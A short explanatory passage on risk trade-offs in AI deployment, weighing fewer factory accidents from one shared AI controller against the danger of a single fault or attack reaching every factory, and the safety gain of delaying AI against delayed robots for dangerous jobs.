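Some choices reduce one risk and increase the other. Suppose every factory replaced its separate control programs with one well-tested AI model that halved the number of accidents. Fewer workers would die in an ordinary year, but a single fault or attack could reach every factory at once. Conversely, delaying powerful AI systems would give researchers more time to make them safe, but it might delay robots that could take over dangerous jobs, and some workers would be injured in the meantime.
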